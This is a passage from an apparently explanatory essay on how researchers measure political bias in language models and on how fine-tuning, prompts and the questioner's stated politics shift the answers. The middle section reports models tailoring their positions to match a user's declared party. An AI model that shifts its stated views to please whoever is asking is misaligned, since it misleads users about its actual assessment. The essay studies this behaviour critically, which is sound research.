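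That conclusion is only weakly supported for ChatGPT, which on average took a position on about 8 of the 105 statements. Training may also not be the only cause of the fall in refusals. The fine-tuned copies had system prompts telling them to reflect progressive or conservative values, while the originals were told only that they were conversational assistants. The team could have separated the effects of training and prompting by giving the originals the same partisan prompts. The figures still show that a forced-choice test can compare an answer the original model gives only because it has to choose with one the fine-tuned model would give anyway.

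Refusals are now less of an obstacle on multiple-choice tests. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked six newer models to answer with a single letter in April 2026, only 6.8 per cent of the replies were unusable.

### Who the model thinks is asking

Those six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed their answers depending on who seemed to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave them the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent. By a finer measure of distance, the shift to the right was eight times as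 large as the shift to the left.

The reason may be that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. On 30 highly partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner gave no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the progressive questioner and 19 per cent for the conservative one. In a separate probe, the models usually took the anonymous questioner for a researcher, pollster or academic.

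A model might instead treat the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The researchers accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, partly because the models that started furthest to the left moved the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80). But those models also had the most room to move, and the correlation is based on only six models.

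Fine-tuning could also shift a model's score by changing its default assumption about its audience. A model trained on posts from a conservative website might start giving users who don't state their politics the answers it already gave self-described conservatives. Its score would move right even though its answers to users who do state their politics stayed the same. Researchers could check for this by stating the questioner's politics in the prompt, before and after training. If the shift disappeared, training would have changed the model's assumption about its audience.

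### When several measures agree

Defenders of these tests reply that different measures usually point the same way. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass partly by citing Rozado's results, which had the same direction across many tests. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that much of the research has poor methods, but argues that so many papers reporting a left-wing lean must be detecting something real. Törnberg and Schimmel's results also support this. Without an introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments, including the Political Compass, where the choice of statements favours a right-wing score.

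Agreement between the measures makes it very unlikely that the left-wing lean is random noise. It is weaker evidence against an error that all the measures share, because most of them make the model choose between fixed options and present it with the same anonymous questioner. When the task changes more, the agreement can break down, as it did between the smartvote questionnaire and real Swiss referendums in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026). In the referendums, the models agreed most with the centre and centre-right parties. Two of the 66 models voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a position between left and right.

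Two questionnaires can also show the same shift when the training text isn't political. Kamal and colleagues repeated their experiment with 8 Values, a test that includes a scale from economic equality to free markets. Training on mathematics problems moved Llama 3 7.5 percentage points towards markets on that scale and 3.20 points to the right on the Political Compass. Agreement between tests is therefore good evidence that a model's answers changed, but a control text is still needed to show why.

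### A test for a convincing experiment

A researcher who wants to know whether conservative newspaper columns make a model more conservative should pair them with progressive columns on the same subjects and of similar length. The control could be columns from the same newspapers about gardening or travel, which would keep the style but remove the politics. All three sets need the same number of examples, converted into prompts and answers in the same way.

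The questions should cover issues that none of the columns discuss, because otherwise a model can score well by repeating what it has read. If the columns are about taxes and immigration, the researcher could ask about prisons or school curricula. The model should answer in its own words. The researcher should word each question several ways and state the questioner's politics in some of the prompts. Judges who don't know which copy wrote an answer would then rate the position the answer takes and record refusals separately. If the judges are language models, people should check a sample of the ratings.

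The researcher also needs to repeat the training itself, using several copies of the model for each set of texts and a different random seed for each copy. Suppose there are three conservative and three progressive copies, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of one point. The gap between the groups' averages would then have to exceed about 2.3 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Suppose instead that the researcher trained one copy on each side and tested each 80 times, with the same standard deviation. If the researcher treated every test as independent, a gap of about 0.3 points would appear significant, even if another round of training would have reversed it.

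The results support the political explanation if, on the unseen issues, the conservative copies end up to the right of the control copies and the progressive copies to the left, with both gaps larger than the differences between repeated training runs. If all three groups move together, the cause is fine-tuning in general. If only one side differs from the control, the experiment supports a claim about that side's text alone.
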